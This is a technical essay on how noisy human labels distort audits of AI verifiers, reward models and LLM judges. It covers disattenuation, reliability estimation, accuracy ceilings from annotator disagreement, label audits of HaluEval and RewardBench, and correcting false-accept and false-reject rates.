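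Lyu and Thompson's data show how much the estimate of a judge's quality can depend on λ. After recalibration, their best judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94, and the judge's prediction errors had a standard deviation of 1.85. To get the share of variance in true quality that the judge explains, we divide 8.5% by λ. The result is 17% if λ is 0.5, which would make the judge weak, and 42% if λ is 0.2, which would make it moderately good.

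### Spearman's correction

The psychologist Charles Spearman faced the same problem with mental tests. Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, introduced a correction for two traits whose tests are both imperfect:

r(true X, true Y) = r(observed X, observed Y)/√(λ_X·λ_Y)

The method, now called *disattenuation*, met much opposition. Spearman (1910) defended it by arguing that a correlation between two things has little scientific value if it depends as much on "the mere efficiency with which they happen to have been measured" as on the things themselves.

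An auditor of a verifier should use only half of the formula and correct for the unreliability of the labels:

r(S, T) = r(S, G)/√λ

In the example this gives 0.690/0.816, or 0.845. The correction should not remove the verifier's own unreliability, because the audit is meant to measure it. If the auditor counted all of e as unreliability, the verifier's reliability would be 1/1.4, and the full formula would give a corrected correlation of exactly 1. The same would happen with any verifier whose scores correlate positively with true quality, however weakly.

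A less obvious version of this mistake can occur with a language-model judge whose scores change between runs on the same answer. Suppose these changes account for half of its error variance, or 0.2. The correlation between two runs is then 1.2/1.4, or 0.857, and using this figure as the judge's reliability raises the corrected correlation to 0.913. That figure is right for a judge that averages its scores over very many runs, but a system that selects answers after a single run gets a verifier with a correlation of 0.845.

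The correction also changes how to read published comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that correlated a judge's scores with expert ratings. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Differences in the experts' reliability may explain part of this range, because a verifier with independent errors cannot have a correlation above √λ with the labels. If a study's experts had a reliability of 0.4, a perfect judge would have reached a correlation of only 0.63. One of the studies reported a correlation of 0.938 for DeepSeek-R1 on one part of a psychosocial safety rubric. Under the same assumptions and ignoring sampling error, those labels must have had a reliability of at least 0.88.

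*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of model judges' bias towards their own answers, found that judges correlated better with people on criteria where people agreed more with one another, such as completeness and helpfulness. The paper concludes that the same criteria are equally hard for people and models. This may be right, but attenuation alone would produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with true quality on each of two criteria. If λ is 0.6 for one and 0.3 for the other, the observed correlations are 0.46 and 0.33, although the judge performs equally well on both.

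### Recovering the variances from two labels

A corrected correlation still doesn't give the size of the verifier's errors. For that the auditor needs Var(e), and two independent labels of each output are enough to estimate it. Write the labels as G₁ = T + d₁ and G₂ = T + d₂. Their errors are unrelated, so everything that the labels have in common comes from true quality:

Var(T) = Cov(G₁, G₂)

b = Cov(S, G₁)/Cov(G₁, G₂)

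Var(e) = Var(S) − Cov(S, G₁)·Cov(S, G₂)/Cov(G₁, G₂)

Var(d₁) = Var(G₁) − Cov(G₁, G₂)

In the example, the auditor observes Var(S) = 1.4, Var(G₁) = Var(G₂) = 1.5, and a covariance of 1 between each pair of variables. The formulas give Var(T) = 1, b = 1, Var(e) = 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 and Var(d₁) = 0.5. The offset a is the average score minus b times the average label, as long as the label errors average zero. These steps don't require normal distributions or equally noisy raters.

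A second label also shows whether the labels or the verifier were perfect in the earlier audit of a million outputs. The covariance between the two labels will be 1 if the labels are perfect and 0.25 if the verifier is perfect.

The estimate of Var(e) also stays the same if raters compress the scale. Suppose both raters use only the middle of it, so that a difference of 1 in true quality moves their labels by 0.8. The covariance between score and label falls to 0.8, and the covariance between the two raters' labels falls to 0.64. The auditor would then estimate b as 1.25 instead of 1. But Var(e) is 1.4 − 0.8²/0.64, which is still 0.4, and the corrected correlation is still 0.845. The auditor can therefore trust the estimated error variance more than any conclusion about whether the verifier stretches or compresses the scale.

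This method recovers the variance of the errors across all outputs, but not the error on any one output. In the example of the four news summaries, the auditor would still not know whether the three-point gap on Draft C came from the verifier or the rater.

### Averaging, instruments and added noise

Averaging several labels reduces the noise before the auditor calculates anything. If the errors are independent, the earlier formula for the ICC of k averaged ratings, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, also gives the reliability of the average: kλ/(1 + (k − 1)λ). In the running example the results are:

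| Labels averaged | Reliability | Correlation with the score | Residual variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.690 | 0.733 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.756 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.797 | 0.511 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.825 | 0.448 |

Even averaging ten labels leaves some attenuation, so it makes sense to correct for the rest. The correction must use the reliability of the average. Suppose that a verifier had a correlation of 0.5 with the mean nuance ratings that Han and colleagues collected. Correcting with the reliability of the mean (0.744) would give 0.58, but using the single-rater reliability (0.492) would give 0.71.

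The formula also works when an auditor can only split the available ratings into two groups. Lyu and Thompson randomly divided each occupation's raters into halves and correlated the half averages across occupations. The median correlation over 200 splits was 0.049. That is the reliability of averages based on half of the ratings, so they applied the formula with k = 2 and got 0.093 for averages based on all of them. Even a judge that knew the true average quality for every occupation would have a correlation of only about 0.30 with the full averages.

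Another method uses the second label as an *instrument*, the economists' term for a variable that helps isolate the error-free part of another. The auditor first predicts G₁ from G₂, then regresses the score on the predictions instead of on G₁. The predictions do not contain the error in G₁. In the example, the slope of the first regression is 2/3, so the variance of the predictions is 2/3. Their covariance with the score is also 2/3, so the second slope is 1, the correct value of b.

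With two labels on the same scale, this gives the same answer as the covariance formula. Unlike that formula, an instrument also works when the labels use different scales. Suppose the second rater gives marks from 0 to 5 rather than from 0 to 10, so that G₂ = T/2 + d₂. The covariance of G₂ with the score and its covariance with G₁ are then both half as large, and their ratio is still b. The second labels could even come from a cheap model, as long as its errors are independent of those of the first rater and the verifier. That condition is hard to meet, because the model may make some of the same errors as the verifier.

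Some statistics, such as the share of labels that exceed a threshold, have no simple correction formula. For these, the auditor can use *simulation-extrapolation*. The auditor adds more noise to the labels, records how the statistic changes, and extends the trend back to the point where the labels would have no noise. In the example, adding error with a variance of 0.5 reduces the slope of S on G from 0.667 to 0.5, and a variance of 1 reduces it to 0.4. The auditor knows from the replicate labels that the original error variance is 0.5, so the trend has to extend back to an added variance of −0.5.

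The result depends on the curve the auditor fits. A quadratic through the three slopes gives 0.90 at zero noise, and one through the corresponding correlations (0.690, 0.598 and 0.535) gives 0.81. The true values are 1 and 0.845, so the method removes most but not all of the distortion here.

### When the correction goes wrong

All these methods depend on an accurate estimate of λ or of the error variance. The table shows what an auditor would conclude from the same scores and labels with different estimates of λ:

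| Assumed reliability | Estimated r(S, T) | Estimated b | Estimated Var(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| 0.80 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.567 |
| 0.667 (correct) | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 | 0.976 | 1.333 | 0.067 |
| 0.40 | 1.091 | 1.667 | −0.267 |

The error variance is the most sensitive to this estimate. An estimate of 0.5 instead of 0.667 makes a verifier with substantial errors look almost perfect. An estimate of 0.4 gives a correlation above 1 and a negative variance, both of which are impossible.

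Corrected correlations can also exceed 1 by chance. If the verifier is nearly perfect, sampling error will push about half of them above 1. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting such values as 1.0. This is harmless in a summary, but it hides how far the value exceeded 1, which can indicate a problem. A value of 1.02 from 100 outputs is probably chance, while 1.3 from 10,000 outputs suggests that the reliability estimate is too low or that the verifier and the labels share mistakes, which also inflate the corrected correlation. Reporting the uncapped value with its confidence interval lets the reader distinguish these cases.

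Correcting the correlation for label noise widens its interval. With 200 outputs and one label each, the observed correlation of 0.690 has a 95% interval of about ±0.07. Dividing by √λ widens this to ±0.09, even if λ is known exactly. If λ is estimated from a separate sample of 200 outputs with two labels each, the uncertainty in λ widens the interval further, to about ±0.10.

When reliability is low, a corrected correlation can be too uncertain to be useful. Lyu and Thompson report a split-half correlation of 0.049 with an interval of 0.010 to 0.087, which corresponds to reliabilities between 0.02 and 0.16. If a judge had a correlation of 0.25 with the occupational averages, the corrected value would be 0.82 at their central estimate, 0.62 at the upper end of the interval and 1.78 at the lower end. Lyu and Thompson describe their calculation as context that depends on its assumptions, not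 as a universal ceiling. Their estimate also doesn't separate disagreement between raters from differences between the tasks each half rated.

Schumacker, citing a 1996 article by Muchinsky, also warns that a corrected correlation is not directly comparable with an uncorrected one and is not suitable for significance tests. The correction does not improve the measurements or their predictive power. In an audit, a corrected correlation of 0.845 means that the verifier was better than it appeared when scored against the noisy labels, but best-of-n will still return the same answers as before.

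The correction falls short when raters share mistakes. If half of the label error variance in the example comes from answers that mislead every rater, the covariance between two labels is 1.25 instead of 1. The estimated reliability rises to 0.833, the corrected correlation reaches only 0.756, and the estimate of Var(e) is 0.6. This assumes that the same answers do not mislead the verifier.

A reliability estimate that is too low has the opposite effect, as in a study of simulated personalities. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave language models a student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to predict the same student's answers to six others. The human data came from 272 students in Taiwan. The researchers tested whether the models reproduce or exaggerate the correlations between traits such as loneliness and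 life satisfaction. They regressed the models' correlations on the human ones, so a slope above 1 means exaggeration.

Noise in the students' answers weakens the human correlations and makes the models appear to exaggerate more than they do. Hsu and colleagues therefore corrected the human correlations, but not the models', and limited the corrected values to between −1 and 1. They estimated reliability with *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how consistently a person answers the items on the same scale.

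For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the corrected slope averaged 1.26 across seven whole questionnaires but 0.79 across their 16 subscales. The models therefore exaggerated human correlations in the first analysis and understated them in the second. Hsu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to four personality subscales with only two items each, whose alphas were between 0.30 and 0.60. If two subscales have alphas of 0.30 and 0.60, the correction formula multiplies their correlation by 2.4. Alpha is unstable with two items, and the designers of the personality questionnaire intended users to estimate its reliability by testing people twice.

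The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Excluding the four subscales raised the average slope only to 0.92. Keeping just the five subscales with alphas of at least 0.80 raised it to 1.30, but left 10 of about 120 correlations. The choice of traits may therefore matter as well as the reliability estimates. The whole-questionnaire figure is also an imperfect reference because it uses a single alpha for 28 empathy items from four different subscales.

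The same problem can arise when auditing a verifier. Two careful raters may understand "helpful" differently, so their labels correlate weakly. If the verifier is meant to predict what the first rater means by "helpful", treating that correlation as the reliability of the first rater's labels would overcorrect the verifier's results.

### Reliability in another set of answers

An auditor may also take λ from another dataset, such as a pilot study with the same raters. This is risky because λ, like kappa, depends on the pool of answers as well as the raters. Suppose the pilot included many deliberately bad answers, so that Var(T) was 4. The same raters, with the same error variance of 0.5, would have a reliability of 0.889. Correcting the running example with this figure would raise the correlation from 0.690 to only 0.732.

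It is safer to carry over the error variance and recalculate λ as 1 − Var(d)/Var(G). In the running example, this gives 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 2/3, which is correct. The method still assumes that the raters are equally erratic on both sets of answers.

Reliability also depends on the level of aggregation. In Lyu and Thompson's data, the estimated reliability was 0.065 for averages by task, 0.093 for averages by occupation and 0.731 for averages over broad families of jobs. Each family contains about 200 ratings, so the individual errors largely cancel out. None of these figures measures how reliable a rating of a single response is.

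For best-of-n the relevant reliability is the one within prompts. Suppose that three quarters of the variance in true quality lies between prompts, because some questions are easier than others. Only 0.25 then remains between answers to the same prompt. If both kinds of error arise separately on each answer, their variances stay at 0.5 and 0.4, and λ falls to 0.25/0.75, or one third:

| Measure | All answers | Within prompts |
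|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 1 | 0.25 |
| Reliability of the labels | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Correlation of score with true quality | 0.845 | 0.620 |
| Correlation of score with label | 0.690 | 0.358 |

The verifier is worse at ranking answers of similar quality, so its true correlation drops from 0.845 to 0.620. Label noise then reduces the observed correlation to 0.358. An auditor who corrected the observed figure with the overall reliability would get 0.439, which is still below the true correlation.

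To find the right value, the auditor subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and from both sets of labels, then applies the covariance formulas to the deviations. The variances and covariances need the usual adjustment for the small number of answers per prompt. In the example, the two labels have a within-prompt covariance of 0.25 and the scores have a within-prompt variance of 0.65, so Var(e) is again 0.4. Estimating Var(T) within prompts takes about three times as much data as estimating it across all answers to the same relative precision, because the labels share less signal.

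These formulas bound how much label error could have affected Landesberg's audit of GPT-5. If independent errors made up a tenth of the labels' total variance, the correction would raise the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.50 and the within-prompt correlation from 0.27 to about 0.38. Label noise would then explain a little under half of the difference between the two uncorrected correlations, but the judge would still be poor at ranking answers to the same prompt. A perfect judge would have a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27 if about 93% of the labels' variance within prompts were error.

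## How annotator disagreement limits measurable accuracy

The corrections so far apply to numerical ratings, but label error also distorts pairwise accuracy, the usual measure for reward models. A verifier that always chose the better answer would still disagree with the label wherever the annotator chose the worse one.

Let the *flip rate* ε be the probability that a label points to the worse answer. Suppose that ε is the same for every pair and that flips are unrelated to the verifier's mistakes. The verifier then matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If its true accuracy is A,

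observed accuracy = A(1 − ε) + (1 − A)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)A

A perfect verifier has A = 1, so its observed accuracy is 1 − ε, the *accuracy ceiling*. A verifier that tosses a coin matches half of the labels on average, however noisy they are. Any verifier that does better than chance therefore has an expected score between 0.5 and 1 − ε.

### From agreement to the ceiling

An auditor can estimate ε from two independent labels of each pair. Two equally accurate annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

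p = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Taking the solution below one half gives

ε = (1 − √(2p − 1))/2

Suppose that annotators agree on 73% of pairs. Then ε is about 0.161 and the ceiling is about 0.839. A verifier that matches 75% of the labels has a true accuracy of (0.75 − 0.161)/(1 − 0.322), or about 0.87. The same score would mean something different with other annotators:

| Agreement p | Flip rate ε | Ceiling | True accuracy if observed accuracy is 0.75 |
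|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.276 | 0.724 | 1.06 |
| 0.65 | 0.226 | 0.774 | 0.96 |
| 0.73 | 0.161 | 0.839 | 0.87 |
| 0.85 | 0.082 | 0.918 | 0.80 |

The value above 1 is impossible and can have the same causes as a corrected correlation above 1. The correction also widens the confidence interval, as it does for correlations. With p = 0.73 and 500 pairs, the 95% interval grows from about ±0.04 to ±0.06.

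The agreement rate between annotators is lower than the highest score a verifier can get, though people often treat the two as the same. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which compared a classifier with human annotators in 13 languages, had as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. In the example, this would put the limit at 0.73, but a perfect verifier would score 0.839. The agreement rate is lower because it counts the mistakes of both annotators, while a perfect verifier loses points only for the mistakes in the labels. A verifier that scores 0.73 is right on 84% of pairs, just like an annotator, and one that scores higher is more accurate than a single annotator.

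The hypothesis also fails with a chance-corrected measure. If each position is equally likely to hold the better answer, Cohen's kappa between the annotators is 2p − 1, or 0.46. A perfect verifier would have a kappa of 1 − 2ε, or 0.68, against the same labels. These two kappas correspond to λ and √λ, respectively, in the formulas for correlations.

Simulations support the distinction. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Richie and colleagues in which models reached an F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, of 67% on data where humans reached 57%. The paper also argues that very uncertain labels make it hard to distinguish an expert from a non-expert. By its account, if each label has only a 60% chance of being right, the expected accuracy is 60% for people and machines alike. Under the simple model above, however, a perfect verifier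 would score 60%, a second annotator 52%, and a coin toss 50%. Experts and non-experts would still be hard to tell apart, because only ten percentage points would separate guessing from perfection.

### When some pairs are harder to label

Annotators find some comparisons easier than others. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label rises from one half towards 1 as the difference in quality between the two answers grows, an assumption that includes the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case. In their numerical examples, where quality is normally distributed, the share of correct labels ranges from 67% to 84%, depending on the annotators' skill and how much the answers differ. These shares are accuracy ceilings, so a ceiling, like reliability, depends on the pairs as well as the annotators.

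Agreement alone no longer determines the ceiling, but it still sets limits. For each pair, let m = 1 − 2ε be the margin between the share of annotators who would choose the better answer and the share who would choose the worse one. It is 1 for a pair on which everyone chooses correctly and 0 for a coin toss. Suppose that ε never exceeds one half, so m is never negative. Averaging over all pairs gives

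p = (1 + average of m²)/2

ceiling = (1 + average of m)/2

Since m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, and the ceiling cannot be lower than p. The square of an average also never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average of m is at most √(2p − 1). Therefore

p ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2p − 1))/2

The upper end applies when every pair has the same flip rate, and the lower end applies when annotators are unanimous on some pairs and toss a coin on the rest. With p = 0.73, the lower end would mean unanimity on 46% of pairs and coin tosses on 54%. The agreement rate is the ceiling only in this case, because a perfect verifier would match all the labels in the first group and half of those in the second, for a total of 73%.

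Yasunaga and colleagues' experts reached a pairwise agreement of 0.83 when given better instructions, which puts the ceiling on measurable accuracy between 0.83 and 0.91. A verifier that scored 0.87 against such labels in a careful audit could be nearly perfect or wrong on several percent of pairs.

### What more labels would settle

A third label per pair does not narrow these limits if the auditor looks only at how often annotators agree. The share of pairs on which all three agree is (1 + 3 × average of m²)/4, which depends on the same average as p. A fourth label adds information because it shows how often annotators split two to two. The table compares three situations that all have p = 0.73. In the middle row, labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and answer quality is normally distributed.

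| Flip rates | Ceiling | Three labels all agree | Four labels all agree | Four labels split 3–1 | Four labels split 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every pair | 0.84 | 59.5% | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.80 | 59.5% | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| Unanimous or coin toss | 0.73 | 59.5% | 53% | 27% | 20% |

Ten labels per pair would make the two cases easy to tell apart. All ten would agree on 17% of pairs if the flip rate were the same for every pair, but on 46% if annotators always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

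Extra labels also show whether majority voting would raise the ceiling. With a uniform flip rate of 0.161, the majority of three annotators is wrong on 7% of pairs, so the ceiling rises from 0.84 to 0.93. A verifier that scored 0.75 against single labels would score about 0.82 against the majority labels. If the disagreement came entirely from coin tosses, a majority of three would be another coin toss, and neither the ceiling nor the verifier's score would change. An auditor who already has three labels per pair can therefore learn something about the ceiling by scoring the verifier against both single labels and majority labels.

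Collecting more labels still cannot identify the pairs with a flip rate above one half, where most annotators choose the worse answer. If a tenth of pairs had a flip rate of 0.839 and the rest had one of 0.161, agreement would still be 0.73, but the ceiling on the measured accuracy of a verifier that was always right would be 0.77 instead of 0.84. A verifier that imitated the annotators could score above that ceiling.

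Sun and colleagues also prove a more general guarantee that links agreement with noisy labels to agreement with the true order. It requires the verifier to match more than 85% of the labels and the annotators to be highly accurate on nearly all pairs. Even if the verifier matches 99% of the labels, the guaranteed true accuracy is at most 60%. The simple formula gives much stronger conclusions because it assumes that verifiers and annotators make unrelated mistakes.

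### How noise changes rankings

If every pair has the same flip rate ε, noise multiplies the expected difference between two verifiers' measured accuracies by 1 − 2ε. This doesn't reverse the expected difference, but it makes chance reversals more common. Suppose two verifiers have true accuracies of 88% and 85%, and their choices differ on 15% of 240 pairs. The worse verifier would score higher about 11% of the time with perfect labels and about 21% of the time with a flip rate of 0.161. With the noisy labels, the auditor would need roughly 2.2 times as many pairs to compare the verifiers as reliably.

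Unequal flip rates can reverse a ranking even with unlimited data. Suppose that half of the pairs are clear, with no label errors, and half are subtle, with a flip rate of 0.4:

| Verifier | True accuracy, clear pairs | True accuracy, subtle pairs | True accuracy, all pairs | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Y | 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 72.5% |

Verifier Y is better overall but scores lower because noisy labels hide most of its advantage on subtle pairs. Correcting both scores with a single flip rate would not fix the ranking, so the auditor would need to estimate accuracy and flip rates separately for each kind of pair. This matters for best-of-n because it depends on these same subtle comparisons.

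### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

Another approach is to estimate the limit on each item and average the results. The lowest error any predictor can achieve on a randomly chosen annotator's label is 1 minus the share of annotators who would choose the most common label. For a pair with a flip rate below one half, this is ε. With only a few labels per item, however, the largest observed share is usually too large, which makes the estimated error floor too low. Suppose three annotators label each item by tossing a coin. They all agree a quarter of the time, which gives an apparent floor of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives one third. The estimate averages 25%, although the true floor is 50%. With ten annotators it still averages only 38%.

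In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied this problem using GoEmotions, a dataset of texts in which annotators marked the emotions they perceived. The dataset averages only 3.41 annotators per text. Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes and compared a public classifier's 38.8% error rate with several estimates of the error floor.

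Estimates of irreducible error can be too low because sparse labels make the texts look less ambiguous than they are, or too high because careless labelling makes them look more ambiguous. Inoshita used statistical models to correct for both problems, and divided each text's annotators into two groups so that the labels used to estimate the error floor were not also used to test the classifier. Depending on the method, the estimated irreducible share of the classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. A share above 1 is impossible, so the highest estimate must be too high or reflect some other mismatch. After varying the settings further, Inoshita concluded only that at least about 33% of the error was irreducible.

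The irreducible share of error also depends on the classifier, since a weaker one makes more avoidable errors. With one estimation method, this share ranged from 0.73 to 1.01 across five classifiers. Having more annotators made the estimates of the floor more consistent. The low and high estimates differed by about 0.05 for BRIGHTER, another emotion dataset, which has 8.5 annotators per text, and by about 0.10 for a four-class version of GoEmotions.

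The 33% figure is for one classifier on GoEmotions emotion labels, and Inoshita does not extend it further, so it should not be used to adjust a reward model's accuracy. The floor also includes real differences in how people read a text, which count as label errors only under some definitions of T. For pairwise preferences, an auditor with two labels per pair can estimate p without the bias from sparse labels and report the range for the ceiling rather than a single estimate.

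### Two audits of the labels

Relabelling individual items shows more directly whether the verifier or the label is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheaper judge that returns probabilities for each verdict but no text. One benchmark, HaluEval, pairs each question with a correct answer and a hallucinated one, and the judges decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. On 240 answers, JEV matched 87.5% of the labels and GPT-6 Astra 86.7%.

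A member of the research team then relabelled every answer on which at least one judge had contradicted the label, along with six controls. This person saw neither the original labels nor the judges' verdicts. A language model labelled the same answers, and one of the researchers decided the cases where the two differed. The audit replaced 28 labels:

| Verdicts before the audit | Answers | Labels replaced | Effect on JEV | Effect on GPT-6 |
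|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges contradicted the label | 26 | 24 | +24 correct | +24 correct |
| Only one judge contradicted the label | 10 | 4 | −4 correct | +4 correct |

JEV's accuracy rose to 95.8% and GPT-6's to 98.3%. The 24 replacements in the top row raised both scores by ten percentage points without affecting the ranking. The other four replacements reversed the ranking, turning JEV's lead of two answers into a deficit of six. If label errors were equally common everywhere, we would expect about one wrong label among the ten answers on which the judges disagreed, but there were four.

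The evidence for the new ranking is still weak. By the audited labels, GPT-6 was right on eight of the ten disagreements, but two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. On all 3,000 HaluEval answers, however, GPT-6 led even with the original labels, by 88.4% to 87.3%. JEV probably led in the smaller set because of sampling luck as well as label error. The corrected accuracies may be too high for both judges, since the audit checked few answers on which both had matched the label.

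Of the 24 wrong labels that both judges had contradicted, 23 were "hallucinated" labels on answers that the evidence supported. A single flip rate does not capture such an imbalance in label errors between correct and incorrect answers.

An earlier audit of RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of responses, had the opposite result. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models. They took 50 of the pairs that their ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled each pair, and their majority verdict agreed with the benchmark on 49 of the 50. Even allowing for sampling error, label mistakes are unlikely to account for more than about 11% of such failures.

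The audit shows that the ten reward models shared weaknesses, so all of them could fail on a pair that was labeled correctly. If their mistakes had been independent, a wrong label would have been the most likely reason for such a failure. When many models fail on a pair, that is therefore a reason to check its label but not to delete it.

The strength of the verifiers also helps to explain why the audits differed. The share of a verifier's apparent mistakes that are really label errors is

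εA / [εA + (1 − ε)(1 − A)]

With a flip rate of 5%, the results are as follows:

| True accuracy of the verifier | Share of apparent mistakes due to wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

When a verifier is wrong as often as the labels are, half of its apparent mistakes are label errors. The reward models in Ahrabian and colleagues' study had no more than about 10 billion parameters, and the best matched 88.1% of RewardBench's labels. In Li and colleagues' newer study, JEV and GPT-6 each matched 92.5%. Their audit included 14 RewardBench pairs on which both judges disagreed with the label, and it upheld four of those labels, overturned five and left five undecided. This is consistent with label errors making up a larger share of apparent mistakes as verifiers improve, but the sample is small and the verdicts are less certain than those for HaluEval.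 The human and the language model that checked the labels gave the same verdict on only 58% of the RewardBench items they checked.

### When a plateau comes from the labels

If successive verifiers all stop improving at about the same accuracy, well below p, and the majority of annotators is rarely wrong, noisy labels cannot explain the plateau. For example, with p = 0.73, verifiers stuck at 0.65 can still gain at least eight percentage points. A plateau between p and (1 + √(2p − 1))/2 is ambiguous. To resolve it, the auditor needs to collect more labels per pair or check the apparent mistakes.

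Li and colleagues' 15 language-model judges scored between 83.7% and 89.9% on HaluEval. If the 28 replaced labels were the only wrong ones among the 240 answers, a perfect judge would have scored 88.3% on those answers before the audit. The strongest judges had therefore probably plateaued at the limit set by the labels, so further progress would hardly show in their scores. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, the same judges ranged from 64.0% to 93.1%. JEV's plateau at 78.6% reflected its own limitations. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 pairs, and the human audit supported GPT-6 on 57 of them and JEV on one.

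A score above the upper limit may mean only that a model has learned the habits of the annotators who labelled its data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) tested models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had found 82–88% agreement between human raters, but this did not limit the models' accuracy on a dataset labelled by a single team. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to reproduce one team's judgement. A reward model trained and tested on labels from the same annotators can do the same, and its errors are then no longer independent of theirs.

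## Correcting false-accept and false-reject rates

When an annotator compares two responses, a mistake swaps the winner and the loser. A pass/fail label can be wrong in two ways, by passing a wrong output or by failing a correct one. One of these mistakes may be much more common than the other, as in the HaluEval audit. To measure a verifier's false-accept and false-reject rates, an auditor therefore needs two error rates for the labels instead of a single flip rate.

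### How label errors mix the columns

Let π be the share of outputs that are correct. The verifier accepts a share v₁ of the correct outputs and a share v₀ of the wrong ones, so its false-reject rate is 1 − v₁ and its false-accept rate is v₀. Annotators label a share h₁ of the correct outputs and a share h₀ of the wrong ones as correct.

Suppose that the verifier accepts 90% of correct and 20% of wrong outputs, and that labels are right 90% of the time in each class (h₁ = 0.9, h₀ = 0.1). The verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. If half of 10,000 outputs are correct, the auditor's table is a mixture of two populations:

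| | Label "correct" | Label "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 4,050 correct, 100 wrong | 450 correct, 900 wrong |
| Verifier rejects | 450 correct, 400 wrong | 50 correct, 3,600 wrong |

With perfect labels, the first column would contain only correct outputs, but label errors have put 500 wrong outputs there and 500 correct outputs in the second column. The auditor sees only the total in each cell. In those totals, the verifier accepts 4,150 of the 5,000 outputs in the first column (83%) and 1,350 of the 5,000 in the second (27%), so both measured error rates are seven percentage points higher than the true rates.

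The distortion is much larger on hard problems. If only 5% of the outputs are correct, annotators label 450 of the 500 correct outputs as correct, but also 950 of the 9,500 wrong ones. Two thirds of the first column then consists of wrong outputs, most of which the verifier properly rejects. It accepts 405 + 190 = 595 of the 1,400 outputs, or about 43%. The verifier and the annotators are as accurate as before:

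| Share of outputs correct | Share of "correct" labels that are right | Apparent acceptance of correct outputs | Apparent acceptance of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 90% | 68% |
| 50% | 90% | 83% | 27% |
| 20% | 69% | 68% | 22% |
| 5% | 32% | 43% | 20% |

Errors in the reference labels can make a verifier seem to reject more correct answers as problems get harder. In the last row of the table, even a perfect verifier would appear to accept only 32% of the correct outputs. An auditor who compares an easy benchmark with a hard one could easily mistake this effect for a decline in the verifier's ability to recognise correct answers, although real verifiers may also decline in this way. On very easy problems, the false-accept rate is misleading instead, because most outputs labelled "wrong" are actually correct.

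The problem does not show up in plain accuracy. In the last row, the verifier's true accuracy is 80.5% and its accuracy against the labels is 74.4%, as the formula for a uniform flip rate predicts.

Label errors can also make a better verifier look worse. Suppose a stricter verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs, as the original does, but never accepts a wrong one. When 5% of outputs are correct, the stricter verifier appears to accept only 29% of the correct ones, while the original appears to accept 43%. The original's figure is higher because it includes wrong outputs that both the verifier and the annotators accepted.

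On hard problems, therefore, the most important requirement for labels is that they rarely pass a wrong output. Reducing h₀ from 10% to 1% would raise the original verifier's apparent acceptance rate from 43% to 78%, while raising h₁ from 90% to 100% would raise it only to 44%.

### Inverting the label errors

An auditor who knows h₁ and h₀ can reverse the mixing. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the calculation in an appendix on imperfect human labels. Let J₁ be the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts and the annotators label as correct, and J₀ the share that the verifier accepts and the annotators label as wrong. Then

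J₁ = h₁·πv₁ + h₀·(1 − π)v₀

J₀ = (1 − h₁)·πv₁ + (1 − h₀)·(1 − π)v₀

The coefficients h₁, h₀, 1 − h₁ and 1 − h₀ form a matrix that turns the true shares πv₁ and (1 − π)v₀ into the observed ones. Its determinant is h₁ − h₀, so the auditor can invert it unless annotators pass correct and wrong outputs equally often. Write q = J₁ + J₀ for the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and r for the share with the label "correct". The solution is

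π = (r − h₀)/(h₁ − h₀)

v₁ = (J₁ − h₀q)/(r − h₀)

v₀ = (h₁q − J₁)/(h₁ − r)

In the hard example, J₁ is 0.0595, q is 0.235 and r is 0.14. The formulas give π = 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, v₁ = 0.036/0.04 = 0.9 and v₀ = 0.152/0.76 = 0.2, which are the true values.

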